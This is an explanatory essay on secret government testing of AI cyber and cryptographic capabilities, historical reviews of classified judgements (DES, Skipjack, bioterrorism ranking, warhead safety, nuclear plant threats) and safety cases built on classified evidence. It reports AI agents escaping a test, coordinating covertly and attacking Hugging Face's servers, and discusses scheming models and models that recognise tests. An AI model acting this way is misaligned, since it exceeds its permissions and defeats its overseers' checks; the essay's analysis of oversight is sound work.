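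Reuters reported on 7 December that the agency was considering security clearances for people in the AI industry who do sensitive cryptography, limits on what commercial users can do, and a right to see any significant code-breaking result first. It was unclear whether these would be formal requirements or who would enforce them. The main objection, given in the headline of Constantin (2026), *NSA AI cryptography curbs*, is that there is "no way to maintain a monopoly over math". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the government was right to make such decisions about encryption.

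Anthropic and OpenAI found the weaknesses through their own tests of cryptographic ability. A benchmark made up mainly of hacking tasks might have given the same models a high score without revealing that they could do new mathematics. Code-breaking is part of the NSA's job, so the agency might have thought to test for it, but nobody outside the process knows whether its benchmark does.

### The case for secrecy

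Publishing a good cyber test can be dangerous because the most realistic tasks require a model to exploit an unrepaired flaw in software that people use. Criminals could learn where the flaw is from the published task. The threshold could also be sensitive. If the NSA set it by comparing models with the hackers of a particular foreign service, publishing it might reveal how much the agency knows about them.

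A thief can also use test results to decide what to steal. VandeHei reported that some intelligence officials feared China could steal the companies' work on encryption and use it to make its own progress. A public ranking of unreleased models would identify the best target. Keeping the results secret reduces this risk but does not remove it, because the government still holds them. The Congressional Research Service warns that collecting model details and cyber threat data in federal systems could attract attackers.

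Public tests also become less reliable over time. Max Fenkell of Scale AI told FedScoop that models learn and "overfit" to widely distributed tests, so a high score may reflect familiarity with the questions. This is a good reason to keep the questions private, but companies and universities routinely do that without classifying them.

Finally, delaying publication can give defenders time. As Sabin notes, some encryption is built into equipment for its whole working life, and replacing it is slow and expensive. Even Anthropic and OpenAI, which know what is wrong and describe their own schedule as aggressive, expect to need until 2027. If they had published their methods in the autumn, attackers could have started work long before most organisations had changed their systems.

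The delay may not last long. Two companies found weaknesses separately within a few months, which suggests that a third group with a strong model could do it too. The joint statement points out that American laboratories are not the only ones, and cites the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. Competitors also now know from the announcement that there is something to find. These facts support a short period of secrecy with a deadline for repairs, but they are poor grounds for indefinite secrecy.

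### The case against it

Mistakes in a test can go uncorrected when few people can see it. An NSA task might contain an error that makes it impossible to solve, or the testers might give a model too little time or poor tools. Either mistake would make a dangerous model look safe. Developers could catch some of these errors if the agency showed them the tasks, but the order lets officials decide whether to do so. In the encryption case, outside experts settled the argument about the published attack in days, but no one has publicly explained why the two official notices contradict each other.

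Secret decisions are also easier to abuse. Early access to a powerful model is commercially valuable, and the government helps decide which organisations get it. Protect Democracy argues that an excluded company cannot know why, and that the public cannot tell whether officials acted from favouritism. The group has no evidence that they did. But the administration had a public dispute with Anthropic in February over military uses of Claude, and in June it suspended the company's best models. The suspension may have been entirely justified by what those models could do. If so, the administration would benefit from being able to show that the dispute played no part.

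Researchers also lose a shared baseline. When CAISI published its results, a university group could test the same model and compare. Without those results, if a company reports a low cyber score and a nonprofit reports a high one, there is no official figure to help settle the disagreement. The complaint adds that companies and independent evaluators cannot know whether their own safety measures match, duplicate or conflict with federal requirements.

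It contrasts this with what happened after AI agents at OpenAI escaped from a test in July and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. OpenAI published a 37-page technical report on 26 August. The evaluation groups METR and Redwood Research published their own analysis the same day, based on about 1,300 transcripts. They found that roughly 1,200 agents had coordinated on an unauthorised message board, and about 700 of them had joined the attack. Other developers could use these findings to look for similar behaviour in their own systems.

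The comparison is imperfect, because a report on a past attack whose causes the company is fixing reveals less than test results showing what an unreleased model can do. It is still a strong argument against the view that publishing details about dangerous cyber capabilities is always reckless. No similar account has appeared of the government's findings on the models it reportedly rejected.

### What could be published without revealing a test

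Protect Democracy asks for the framework's text, the terms of participation, the participants' identities, and the process and criteria for granting access, but not for the classified benchmarks or thresholds. Most of the requested information is administrative. Rules on how a company submits a model, how long the review lasts and how officials protect trade secrets would not help anyone attack a computer. The executive order already discloses the framework's outline.

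The chemistry test from October shows that a government partner can publish much more than that. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026), which uses CAISI's new name, describes the test's 600 questions on subjects such as molecular design and synthesis. Experts chose the questions, and reviewers with PhD-level knowledge checked them. Scale tested about 30 frontier models, which were generally right about half the time, and the best scored about 67 per cent. The models usually answered questions even when they identified a possible harmful use.

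Scale kept the test data private, so readers cannot check individual questions, but they can see how large the test is, what it covers and how models compare. The NSA could publish similar details for models already on sale. It would have to be more careful with unreleased models, since even a total score might help a thief choose which one to steal.

Whether to name the trusted partners is a harder question. The government says their names come from confidential customer lists. A small hospital or power company might also prefer attackers not to know when it is testing a new defence. To protect these organisations, officials could withhold their names but publish the selection criteria and the number of partners in each industry.

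The table sets out what publishing each part of the process might give away.

| Part of the process | Public so far | What publication might give away |
|---|---|---|
| Legal authority and agencies' roles | Only what the order contains | Nothing about the tests |
| Rules for submitting and reviewing models | No | Very little |
| Broad subjects tested, such as whether code-breaking is included | No | The government's general priorities |
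| Yearly numbers of models tested, covered, delayed and rejected | No | Little, if the totals do not identify a company |
| Criteria for choosing trusted partners | No | Little, provided the partners' names stay private |
| Overall scores of models already on sale | CAISI published some before the halt | Little, since others can test the same models |
| Exact threshold | No | What the NSA considers dangerous, and how to stay just below it |
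| Test tasks, unrepaired flaws and attack methods | No | Direct help for attackers |

The yearly numbers would be especially useful because they would show whether the tests have any effect. If the NSA had examined 40 models and delayed none, readers might wonder whether its threshold was too high. If it had stopped ten, Congress could ask which law allowed it to, since the order disclaims any licensing power. Only a few companies make frontier models, so officials might have to combine a full year's results to avoid identifying a company.

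## How have conclusions drawn from secret knowledge held up in other fields?

Governments have long asked the public to trust conclusions drawn from secret evidence, and some of that evidence has since become public. Five American cases are documented well enough to compare: two ciphers, a ranking of biological weapons, a review of nuclear warheads and a rule for guarding nuclear power plants.

### The Data Encryption Standard

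In the early 1970s the US government wanted a single cipher to protect its unclassified data. The National Bureau of Standards, which later became NIST, chose a design from IBM and adopted it in 1977 as the Data Encryption Standard (DES). The bureau published the whole cipher, so anyone could build it or try to break it, but IBM and the NSA kept the reasons for the design secret.

Suspicion fell on eight tables called S-boxes, each of which turns six bits into four. *Report of the Workshop on Cryptography in Support of Computer Security* (Branstad, Gait and Katzke, 1977) describes a meeting of 42 experts in September 1976 to look for weaknesses. IBM's designer admitted that the tables were not random, but said that some of the criteria behind them coincided with classified ones and that his team had agreed not to disclose those criteria. One participant had found no weakness, but thought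 the structure might resemble one that could hide a trapdoor, a deliberate flaw that lets its maker read messages. Most of the others believed IBM when it said it had chosen the tables to strengthen the cipher, though they had no way to check.

They were right to believe it. Coppersmith (1994), in *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks*, disclosed that the IBM team, of which he had been a member, knew about differential cryptanalysis by 1974. In this attack, someone obtains the encryptions of many pairs of messages that differ in a chosen way and studies how the difference passes through the cipher. DES mixes in its key with an operation called XOR (⊕), which compares two bits and gives 1 if they differ. For two messages a and b and a key k,

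(a ⊕ k) ⊕ (b ⊕ k) = a ⊕ b

The key cancels out, so the attacker can know what difference enters an S-box without it. If one output difference is especially likely, the attacker can follow a probable pattern through the cipher's 16 rounds and eventually deduce the key.

The designers therefore required that, for any input difference, no more than 8 of the 32 possible pairs should give the same output difference. They took special care over the attacker's best option, a pattern that involves three neighbouring S-boxes on every second round. In the finished cipher, the pattern gets through each of those rounds with a probability of at most 35/8192. An attacker has to follow it for about 12 rounds, and the S-boxes are active in six of them, so the overall probability is

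(35/8192)⁶ ≈ 1/(1.6 × 10¹⁴)

This fits the estimate by Eli Biham and Adi Shamir, who published the attack in the early 1990s. They calculated that an attacker would need about 160 trillion chosen messages, all encrypted on a machine that held the victim's key.

Secret knowledge had made DES stronger, but that knowledge was incomplete. In the early 1990s Mitsuru Matsui, a Japanese cryptographer, developed another attack, linear cryptanalysis, which needs less data. A stricter rule for the S-boxes would have given more protection against it, but Coppersmith did not recall the team using one. The NSA may not have known about the attack in the 1970s, or it may have known and not told IBM.

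The other public complaint about DES, that its 56-bit key was too short, did not depend on secret mathematics. An attacker with a fast enough machine can try all 2⁵⁶ keys. People at the 1976 workshop estimated that such a machine would cost between $20 million and $200 million. They concluded that 56 bits was adequate for business at the time, and that 48 bits would be too short for most uses.

The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence, which oversees the NSA, then carried out a classified study. According to its *Unclassified Summary* (1978), the NSA had not tampered with the design of DES but had "convinced IBM that a reduced key size was sufficient". The committee said it could not settle the scientific argument about key length, but it reported that the great majority of the scientists it consulted thought DES would be secure enough for at least five to ten years.

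As far as anyone can tell, nothing in the Senate summary was false, but it left out that the NSA, which had certified the cipher, also had a reason to want it breakable. The agency worried that foreign governments, drug traffickers and terrorists would use a strong public standard. It wanted a cipher that would resist everything except a massive search for the key, which someone with very expensive equipment might still manage. In an internal history that it has since declassified, the NSA acknowledged that it had tried to get IBM to cut the key from 64 bits to 48, and that 56 was a compromise.

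In July 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, announced a machine that had cost less than $250,000 and had found a DES key in 56 hours. It checked 88 billion keys a second and found the right one after trying about a quarter of the possible keys. At that speed, trying every 48-bit key would have taken 53 minutes, and trying every 64-bit key would have taken more than six years.

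The scientists' 1978 estimate was therefore reasonable, and the mistake was to keep trusting DES for so long afterwards. Dr. Dobb's, a programming magazine, pointed out that only weeks earlier a senior Justice Department official had denied that the FBI could crack DES.

### Skipjack and the Clipper chip

In April 1993 President Bill Clinton announced a chip, called Clipper, that would encrypt telephone calls but let the police listen in with legal authority. With each call, the chip sent a block of data called the law enforcement access field, which contained the call's key in encrypted form. Two agencies would each hold half of what the police needed to decrypt it. The NSA had designed the cipher, Skipjack, and classified it Secret.

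To reassure the public, the government invited eleven outside experts to get security clearances, study Skipjack and report publicly on its strength. Five accepted. One had led the IBM team behind DES, another worked at the Sandia weapons laboratory, and a third was working on an AT&T telephone device that would contain the chip.

In *SKIPJACK Review Interim Report*, Brickell, Denning and colleagues (1993) acknowledged the limits of their work. They met for three days in June and three in July, and finished their report a week later. A full evaluation would have taken many years of labour, so they mainly reviewed how the NSA had designed and tested the cipher. They also ran some tests of their own on an NSA supercomputer, with help from the agency's staff.

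Skipjack's key has 80 bits, 24 more than that of DES, so trying every key takes 2²⁴ times as long. If the cost of computing halves every 18 months, the cost of breaking Skipjack this way will fall to the 1993 cost of breaking DES after 24 × 1.5 = 36 years. The panel concluded that there was no significant risk that anyone would break Skipjack by a shortcut, or by trying every key within 30 to 40 years. It also concluded that the cipher would be just as strong if its design became public.

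The panel planned to cover the key-escrow system, which gave the police their access, in a final report that seems never to have appeared. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T Bell Laboratories, found a flaw in that system. A receiving chip decrypted a message only if the access field contained a valid 16-bit checksum. Without knowing anything about Skipjack's inner workings, Blaze fed random access fields to a prototype card that used the same system until the card accepted one. Each field had a 1 in 65,536 chance of passing, and the search took about 42 minutes on average. A user could then send strongly encrypted messages with an access field that was useless to the police.

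Blaze's discovery also weakened the case for keeping Skipjack secret. The panel had accepted that the design must stay classified partly because anyone who knew it could build devices without working police access, but Blaze had defeated that access without knowing the design.

The NSA declassified the Skipjack cipher in June 1998. After a week's work, Biham, Biryukov and colleagues (1998), in *Cryptanalysis of SkipJack-3XOR in 2^20 time using 2^9 chosen plaintexts*, described how to break a variant in about a million steps. The variant differed from Skipjack only in lacking three of its 320 XOR operations. Biham, Biryukov and Shamir then attacked 31 of Skipjack's 32 rounds using "impossible differentials", differences between messages that can never arise in the cipher. If a guessed key would produce one, the attacker can rule that key out. This attack takes roughly 2⁷⁸ steps, which is only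 slightly faster than trying all 2⁸⁰ keys.

Nobody has published a comparable attack on the full cipher, so the panel's conclusion about shortcuts still stands. But the known attack stopped only one round short, which users would have wanted to know in 1993. The panel probably couldn't have told them, because the technique was not yet in the open literature. The NSA may have known how many rounds Skipjack needed, or it may have been lucky. The 30-to-40-year forecast looks weaker. Skipjack's key was getting too short, so NIST stopped approving the cipher for encrypting federal data after 2010.

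### The bioterrorism risk assessment

The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) completed its first bioterrorism risk assessment in 2006 and classified it Secret. The assessment ranked 28 biological agents by expected deaths from each. DHS then asked the National Research Council, part of the US National Academies, to review the method, and declassified parts of the assessment so that the reviewers could publish. The review committee's 13 members included statisticians, a physician and a former intelligence official.

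*Description and Analysis of the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk*, a chapter of a National Research Council report, describes the department's model as a tree with 17 stages. The stages include which target and agent the terrorists choose, how they produce and transport the agent, and whether the authorities stop them. Experts estimated a probability for each branch. A computer multiplied the probabilities along each path and combined the result with the expected deaths.

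Five committee members explained their main objection in a separate article, *Scientists Urge DHS to Improve Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (Parnell, Borio and colleagues, 2008). They argue that DHS modelled terrorists' decisions as if they were earthquakes or reactor failures, whereas terrorists look for weaknesses and choose accordingly. In an invented example, terrorists can choose between two agents, one that would kill 10,000 people and one that would kill 8,000, and experts think the two choices equally likely, so the expected toll is 9,000. The government then stockpiles a treatment that cuts the first figure to 1,000, and the model's expected toll halves to 4,500. But terrorists who know about the stockpile will choose the other agent and kill 8,000.

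The National Research Council's *Department of Homeland Security Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (2008) reported mathematical mistakes that had corrupted results in the assessment by the Department of Homeland Security (DHS). DHS had not written down a complete mathematical model until the council's committee asked for one. It had also divided all its results by a number it did not disclose, so even the committee could not recover the expected deaths. The committee found gaps in the list of hazards as well. Only one of the 28 agents was engineered, and the model left out attacks that used more than one agent. The committee advised the government not to base decisions on the assessment until DHS had fixed it.

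DHS received a draft in January 2008 for a security review, which is supposed to check that a text reveals no secrets, but it also disputed the conclusions. DHS (2008) replied that intelligence analysts had already taken terrorists' aims into account when they estimated the probabilities. It also doubted that terrorists could work out which attack would kill the most people. It admitted one mathematical error but said this had not affected the results. It also pointed to a simpler parallel analysis that had confirmed 75 to 80 per cent of the rankings.

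The point about terrorists' limited knowledge is good. The appeal to analysts' judgement is weaker, because a probability that was right before the government bought its stockpile may be wrong afterwards. People without a clearance can follow both arguments, but they cannot tell who is right about the mathematical errors because the full calculations are not public.

The committee had been much milder in an interim report in early 2007, when it called the method adequate but incomplete. It later said that it had not yet received the full assessment, which officials had only described to it, and that reading the document changed its opinion. DHS answered that its security records showed copies going to the chairman and another member in October 2006.

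The National Research Council (2008) acknowledges that the committee revised a few statements after the security review because readers might misinterpret them. The council published the report in September with its harsh verdict unchanged. DHS promised to adopt all the recommendations it considered "credible, substantiated and actionable".

### The Drell panel on nuclear weapons safety

In 1990 the House Armed Services Committee asked three physicists to examine whether American nuclear weapons could accidentally explode or scatter plutonium. Sidney Drell of Stanford University chaired the panel, which also included John Foster, a former director of the Livermore laboratory, and Charles Townes, a Nobel laureate. All three had advised the government on secret matters for decades. They saw classified designs and safety studies, and published an unclassified report that December.

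If the explosive in an American warhead goes off at any single point, the chance of a nuclear yield greater than four pounds of TNT must be less than one in a million. In the late 1980s, faster computers let the laboratories simulate such accidents in three dimensions for the first time. The panel told the public that, for some warheads, the risk of a nuclear explosion was greater than the laboratories had believed. Critics without access could not have made that correction, because it required the real designs and computer programs that the laboratories had checked against secret tests.

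Insiders had long known about other problems. Safety engineers at Sandia had argued since 1974 that the government should modify or retire older weapons whose electrical systems might fail dangerously in a fire or crash. One of these, a short-range missile called SRAM-A, stayed on alert bombers until the press and Congress took up the matter in 1990.

The panel also criticised the W88, a new warhead for the Navy's Trident II missile. The warheads sat around the missile's third-stage motor, whose propellant could detonate, and they contained a conventional explosive that was easier to set off by accident than the available alternative. The Navy had accepted this to save weight. The panel asked for a new review of the design, but the Navy kept it. The refurbished W88s that the NNSA began to deliver in 2021 still contained conventional explosive.

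Later disclosures about older weapons supported the panel's general concern. In 2013 the journalist Eric Schlosser obtained a 1969 memo by a Sandia safety expert about two hydrogen bombs that had fallen on North Carolina when a bomber broke up in 1961. The expert concluded that a single low-voltage switch had kept one of them from exploding.

### The design basis threat

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission requires the guards at every US nuclear power plant to be able to stop the attackers described in a "design basis threat". The general terms are public and include well-trained, armed attackers who are willing to die, help from an insider, and vehicle bombs. The number of attackers and the details of their weapons are "safeguards information", which is unclassified but restricted by law. President Trump's 2026 order on AI cyber tests similarly has a public outline and a secret threshold.

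For years the list left out truck bombs, although one had killed 241 American servicemen in Beirut in 1983. In 1991 two campaign groups petitioned the commission to add a larger vehicle threat, and it refused. In February 1993 an intruder drove a car through the gate of the Three Mile Island plant, and terrorists set off a van bomb under the World Trade Center. The commission added vehicle bombs in 1994.

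After the attacks of September 2001, the commission revised its description of the threat again. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reviewed the revision process and published its findings in March 2006. It found the process generally logical. Trained staff had studied what terrorists had shown they could do, and the new description included more attackers and a larger vehicle bomb. But the staff had also asked the nuclear industry to comment on a draft, and after the industry objected to certain weapons, the staff removed some of them.

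The commission's officials attributed the changes to further study of the intelligence. GAO thought the process still made it look as if the industry's view of what was reasonable had shaped the list. It also found that the commissioners had no explicit criteria for deciding what a private guard force should have to face. It recommended that they set some and that a different office collect the industry's comments.

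A reader of GAO's report can judge these criticisms without knowing how many attackers the guards must stop, but not whether that number is high enough. The commission's mock attacks on plants can't show whether it is, because they test only whether the guards can defeat the listed threat. No armed group has attacked an American nuclear plant since the revision, so no real attack has tested the number either. In 2007 the commission left deliberate aircraft crashes out of the threat, saying publicly that stopping them was the job of the military and other authorities, so critics can at least argue with that decision.

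### What cleared reviewers caught and what they missed

| Case | What was secret | Who reviewed it with access | What the public received at the time | What came out later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DES | Design criteria, including knowledge of differential cryptanalysis | NSA and the Senate committee | The full cipher and a summary of the Senate study | The S-boxes were sound, the NSA had wanted a shorter key, and a cheap machine could find the key |
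| Skipjack | The cipher itself | Five outside experts | Three conclusions, with reasons | A way round police access, and an attack on 31 of 32 rounds |
| Bioterrorism assessment | The ranking and much of the model | National Research Council committee | A detailed critique of the method | Little that would settle the dispute over errors |
| Nuclear weapons safety | Warhead designs and safety studies | Drell panel | An unclassified report that named particular weapons | A memo on a near-disaster in 1961 |
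| Design basis threat | Number of attackers and details of their weapons | GAO | The threat's general terms and GAO's findings on the process | Nothing that tests the secret details |

The cleared reviewers were best at finding faults in how officials had reasoned or made decisions. The bioterrorism committee could see that fixed probabilities do not describe an enemy who adapts, and GAO could see who had commented on the draft threat. They could also publish these criticisms almost in full, because describing bad reasoning seldom reveals a weapon design or a weakness in security.

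People without access found DES's short key, the hole in Clipper's police access and the omission of truck bombs. In each case they had something to examine. The bureau had published DES, Blaze had a card he could feed random data, and anyone who followed the news knew about truck bombs. Outsiders found much less wrong with the bioterrorism assessment before 2008, when they had neither the model nor a working copy to test.

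For years, neither group could find some of the errors. The laboratories needed better computers to discover that certain warheads were less safe than they had thought, and neither Skipjack's panel nor its public critics knew about impossible differentials in 1993. Even an honest, competent review can therefore be out of date within a few years, which is a reason to repeat it.

The scope of a review mattered at least as much as the reviewers' skill. Skipjack's panel was right about the cipher, but Clipper's most damaging flaw was in the part of the system the panel had put off reviewing. Its members had warned that the security of the calls depended on the whole system, yet the public verdict covered only the cipher. The bioterrorism committee went beyond its task, which was to review the assessment's method. DHS complained that more than a third of the committee's 13 recommendations concerned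 the assessment's scope. Some of the committee's most useful advice, such as including more engineered agents, fell outside its task.

Reviewers' independence is harder to judge from a list of their names. Drell, Foster and Townes were insiders, yet they publicly criticised a new Navy warhead. They worked for Congress and could draw on an existing disagreement between the laboratories' safety engineers and the armed services. The Skipjack panel heard mainly from NSA staff who had built the cipher or failed to break it, and it had no time to repeat their work. Reviewers of secret AI tests are likely to be in much the same position as the Skipjack panel if their only source is the agency that ran the tests.

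Officials' narrow technical claims also held up better than their broader judgements. The NSA and IBM were right about the S-boxes, and the NSA seems to have been right that Skipjack had no shortcut. The weaker conclusions, about what to protect against and for how long, most closely resemble hazard identification. In some of these, the agency or an industry had something to gain.

### The limits of five cases

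Five cases cannot show how often secret conclusions are wrong. Even if they were a random sample and all five had held up, the true failure rate could still be as high as 45 per cent at the 95 per cent confidence level, since 0.55⁵ is about 0.05. They are not a random sample, because they became famous when the government let outsiders look or later released documents, and often because there was a public dispute. They therefore exclude secret reviews that worked without attracting attention and mistakes that remain classified.

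The cases are also not independent. All five are American, the NSA was involved in both ciphers, and the engineer who led IBM's work on DES later sat on the Skipjack panel.

Judgements about a cipher's strength are also unusually easy to check later. Once the NSA published Skipjack, any mathematician could try to break it, and a successful attack would have proved the panel wrong. A ranking of pathogens or an estimate of how many people might storm a power plant has no comparable test. Years without an attack may mean that the estimate was right, that the defences deterred someone, or that nobody tried.

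## How can a safety case rest on evidence that its readers cannot see?

Suppose NNSA scientists test a new AI model on one difficult step in building a nuclear weapon and find that it gives no serious help. The developer wants to use this result in its safety case. But the step is Restricted Data, so most readers and most of the developer's own staff are not allowed to know what the model failed to do. If the developer writes only that the government found no cause for concern, readers have to take the whole claim on trust.

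Much of the argument can be public, though. The developer and the agency could divide it into a public claim, a sanitised summary of the evidence, an attestation (a signed statement by someone who has seen the evidence), a classified annex, and a public record of what officials withheld. No agency appears to have published a nuclear safety case in this form, but outside reviewers of AI companies have tried several of these parts when dealing with commercial secrets.

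### The public claim

For the invented model, the claim might read:

> With its safeguards removed, and with web search and programming tools, version 2 of the model would save a team of ten physicists and engineers less than three months' work on the classified step. This claim expires on 30 June, or earlier if the developer makes the model more capable.

The wording is this specific because a vaguer claim would be hard to test. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of Meta, which announced that it had not detected meaningful help for malicious users from its Llama 3.1 model. Readers could not tell whether Meta had tested the model with or without its safeguards. This matters because a model that refuses a question may still be able to answer it, and someone may later find a way round the refusal.

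Barrett and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, examined Google DeepMind's argument that its Gemini 2.5 Pro model could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals its developers did not intend. DeepMind had not defined "severe harm" in the safety case, so the reviewers had to choose their own definition, which included any single incident costing more than $1 billion. They also could not tell whether the claim covered the tools and long-term memory a user might add to the model.

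The developer should publish its reasoning too. In the nuclear example, the claim follows if the testers tried every important way in which the model could help with the step, got the model to perform at its best, would have recognised useful help, and saw none. Any reader can check that logic. Uncleared AI specialists can also check whether the testers got the model to perform at its best, since that has little to do with weapons.

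Outsiders can find serious mistakes this way. DeepMind had argued that a scheming model could cause severe harm only if it was as stealthy as the most skilled humans and understood its own situation. Barrett's team of six, who each worked about one day a week for three months, answered with two well-known accidents. In 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, and in 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million after installing bad software that ran for 45 minutes. Neither accident involved stealth. The reviewers needed no secret information to find these accidents, which weaken one of DeepMind's premises but do not prove that Gemini was dangerous.

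### What a clean result is worth

The most useful number in the sanitised summary would be the test's sensitivity, the probability that it detects a dangerous capability when the model has it. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, shows how much depends on it. Let p be the reader's estimate, before the test, of the chance that the model has the capability. Let s be the sensitivity and c the chance of a clean result when the model does not have the capability. After a clean result, the chance that the model has it is

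p(1 − s) / [p(1 − s) + (1 − p)c]

Suppose the reader starts at 10 per cent and c is 95 per cent. If the sensitivity is 90 per cent, a clean result lowers the chance to

0.01 / (0.01 + 0.855) ≈ 1.2 per cent

If the sensitivity is only 50 per cent, the same clean result lowers it to

0.05 / (0.05 + 0.855) ≈ 5.5 per cent

An agency could truthfully announce "no serious help found" in both cases, although the remaining danger is almost five times as great in one as in the other. Readers who start with a different estimate can also use the published sensitivity, as the table shows.

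| Test sensitivity | Chance after a clean result, starting from 10% | Chance after a clean result, starting from 30% |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 8.6% | 26.5% |
| 50% | 5.5% | 18.4% |
| 90% | 1.2% | 4.3% |
| 99% | 0.12% | 0.45% |

An agency can measure sensitivity on models it knows have the capability. On a classified computer, it could train several models on the secret material, confirm that they can explain the step, mix them with ordinary models, and see how many a separate team of testers picks out. If the testers caught ten out of ten, the sensitivity would be at least 74 per cent at the 95 per cent confidence level, because 0.74¹⁰ is about 0.05. To show at least 90 per cent, they would have to catch 29 out of 29. The trained models would be dangerous, so the agency would have to guard them like weapon designs and delete them afterwards.

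The measured figure will probably be too high, because a model trained to explain a secret may reveal it more readily than one that worked it out alone. A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might act against people's interests and agreed that the risk of catastrophe was very low. Its main disagreement was about how sensitive Anthropic's tests for such behaviour were, partly because the model might have known that it was being tested. METR added that its confidence rested partly on the public having already used the model for weeks without a major incident. Weeks without an incident are much weaker evidence about nuclear weapons, since a secret programme would take years and keep its progress hidden.

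Sensitivity also covers only the kinds of help that the agency thought of. Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that the model's help, if it exists, is of a kind that nobody listed, and that the test would miss it. The overall sensitivity is then 0.8 × 0.9, or 72 per cent, and a clean result lowers the reader's probability that the model can help from 10 per cent to 3.2 per cent, instead of 1.2 per cent. The 20 per cent is a guess about how likely the list of hazards is to be incomplete, and nobody can measure it as they can measure sensitivity.

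Publishing the sensitivity would reveal very little about the questions. A low sensitivity might encourage an attacker, but that is also when readers of the safety case most need to know it.

### When can a summary replace a secret document?

American courts already have a test for whether a substitute for classified evidence is good enough. A defendant in a criminal trial may need a classified document that the government does not want to disclose. Under the Classified Information Procedures Act of 1980, the government can ask the judge to accept a summary instead, or a statement admitting the facts that the document would tend to prove. The judge must agree if the substitute gives the defendant "substantially the same ability to make his defense" as the document would.

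By an equivalent standard, the summary in a safety case should give a reader substantially the same ability to challenge the conclusion as the secret evidence would. "The model passed" does not meet this standard. A better summary would give the number of tasks, the testers' qualifications, the hours they spent, the tools the model had, and the sensitivity. A reader could then object that 20 hours was too short or that the model should have had more computing power. But no summary is likely to let an uncleared reader challenge the choice of tasks, because that requires knowing what the secret step is. The developer should admit that this part of the argument depends on the attestation alone.

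Someone also has to compare the summary with the original, as the judge does. For example, in August 2026 Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, but by less than a factor of two. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the central estimate in the private version was just below two. Anthropic thought that figure was more likely too high than too low, but also considered it plausible that the true factor exceeded two. METR, which had read the private version, calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. The public statement was defensible, but it would have fitted a factor of 1.4 just as well, so readers could not tell how close the company was to its own threshold of two.

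The Act also lets the judge dismiss the charges or rule against the government on the issue in question if the judge rejects the substitute and the attorney general still refuses to disclose the document. AI developers face no comparable penalty for withholding evidence. A regulator could create one by treating a premise as unproven whenever the summary is inadequate and no independent person has confirmed the evidence behind it.

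### The attestation and the annex

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) is a good model for the attestation. Anthropic gave METR redacted and unredacted versions of its report and asked it to comment publicly on the scope of the redactions, the stated reasons for them, the balance between the company's interests and the public's, and whether any redactions mattered to METR's disagreements with the report. METR found the redactions fairly small, clearly marked and reasonable. It also persuaded Anthropic to publish more about how it had ruled out a dramatic difference in capability between two of its models.

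A cleared scientist could answer the same questions about the nuclear annex. The attestation might read:

> I read the whole annex. It contains 40 tasks, all on the step named in the claim. The testers used version 2 without safeguards. In a blind trial, they detected 27 of 30 models that had the capability. One tester disagreed with the conclusion, and the annex includes her reasons.

Another cleared person could check every fact in this statement. If the scientist had written only "in my judgement, the model is safe", the statement would have been much less useful. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that outsiders usually have to trust an evaluator not to lie, but that with enough published evidence they do not have to trust its judgement on hard scientific questions. They can also tell competent evaluators from those who are too friendly to the company.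 Cotra was writing about the danger of losing control of AI, where most of the evidence could in principle be public. Less of it can be public in the nuclear case, so the signer should describe as much of the rest as possible in plain facts.

The detail about the dissenting tester matters because disagreement inside an agency is often the first sign of a problem, as it was for some of the warheads the Drell panel examined. During its 2025 review, METR similarly asked Anthropic whether any employee had reported concerns about the risk report as a whistleblower. It also sent the company a checklist of assumptions to confirm. An agency can answer such questions publicly without revealing anything about a weapon.

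The annex contains everything else, including a description of the step, why it is difficult, the tasks, the model's answers and the grades. If each sentence of the public summary cites a numbered paragraph of the annex, a new reviewer can check the summary in a day or two instead of starting again. The citations also make unsupported sentences easier to notice.

It is easier for a signer to compare two versions of a document than to notice what is missing from both. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* covers a section of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. For that review, METR saw five passages that Anthropic had cut from the public version and received answers to more than two dozen questions, but it did not review whether Anthropic was right to leave other non-public evidence out of the report. The nuclear scientist should therefore also state whether the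 annex includes all the tests the agency ran or only those it selected.

### A public record of what is missing

In *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, Navaie (2026) proposes rules for researchers who want to withhold dangerous or commercially sensitive results. They could publish everything, publish with redactions, share the results only with vetted outsiders, or publish later. A committee that includes an independent safety reviewer and an outside expert would complete and sign a form. The form would explain who could misuse the material, how likely and serious the harm would be, whether redaction or limited access would prevent it, which level of disclosure applies, and when to reconsider. If any part was missing, the committee would have a reason to refuse the restriction.

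The form could stay private, but a public log would record the level of disclosure, the types of material withheld, the review date and the names of the committee members. Anyone could contest a restriction on the grounds that it was too broad, the committee was not independent enough, or the review date had passed. A new committee would then decide, and at least half of its members must not have taken part in the original decision.

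For the invented nuclear test, the log might show that the Department of Energy withheld the description of the step, the 40 tasks and the model's answers because they were Restricted Data. It might also show that a named official approved this and would review the summary in a year. The review would have to cover the summary because the secret itself may never be made public.

Navaie's appeal procedure needs a similar change. A committee of researchers cannot overrule a classification decision, but it could decide that officials cut more from the summary than the law required. Naming the signers is a good idea because it gives them more reason to take care. But the names could give foreign intelligence services a list of people who know about warhead design, so a senior official whose job is already public should probably sign the log.

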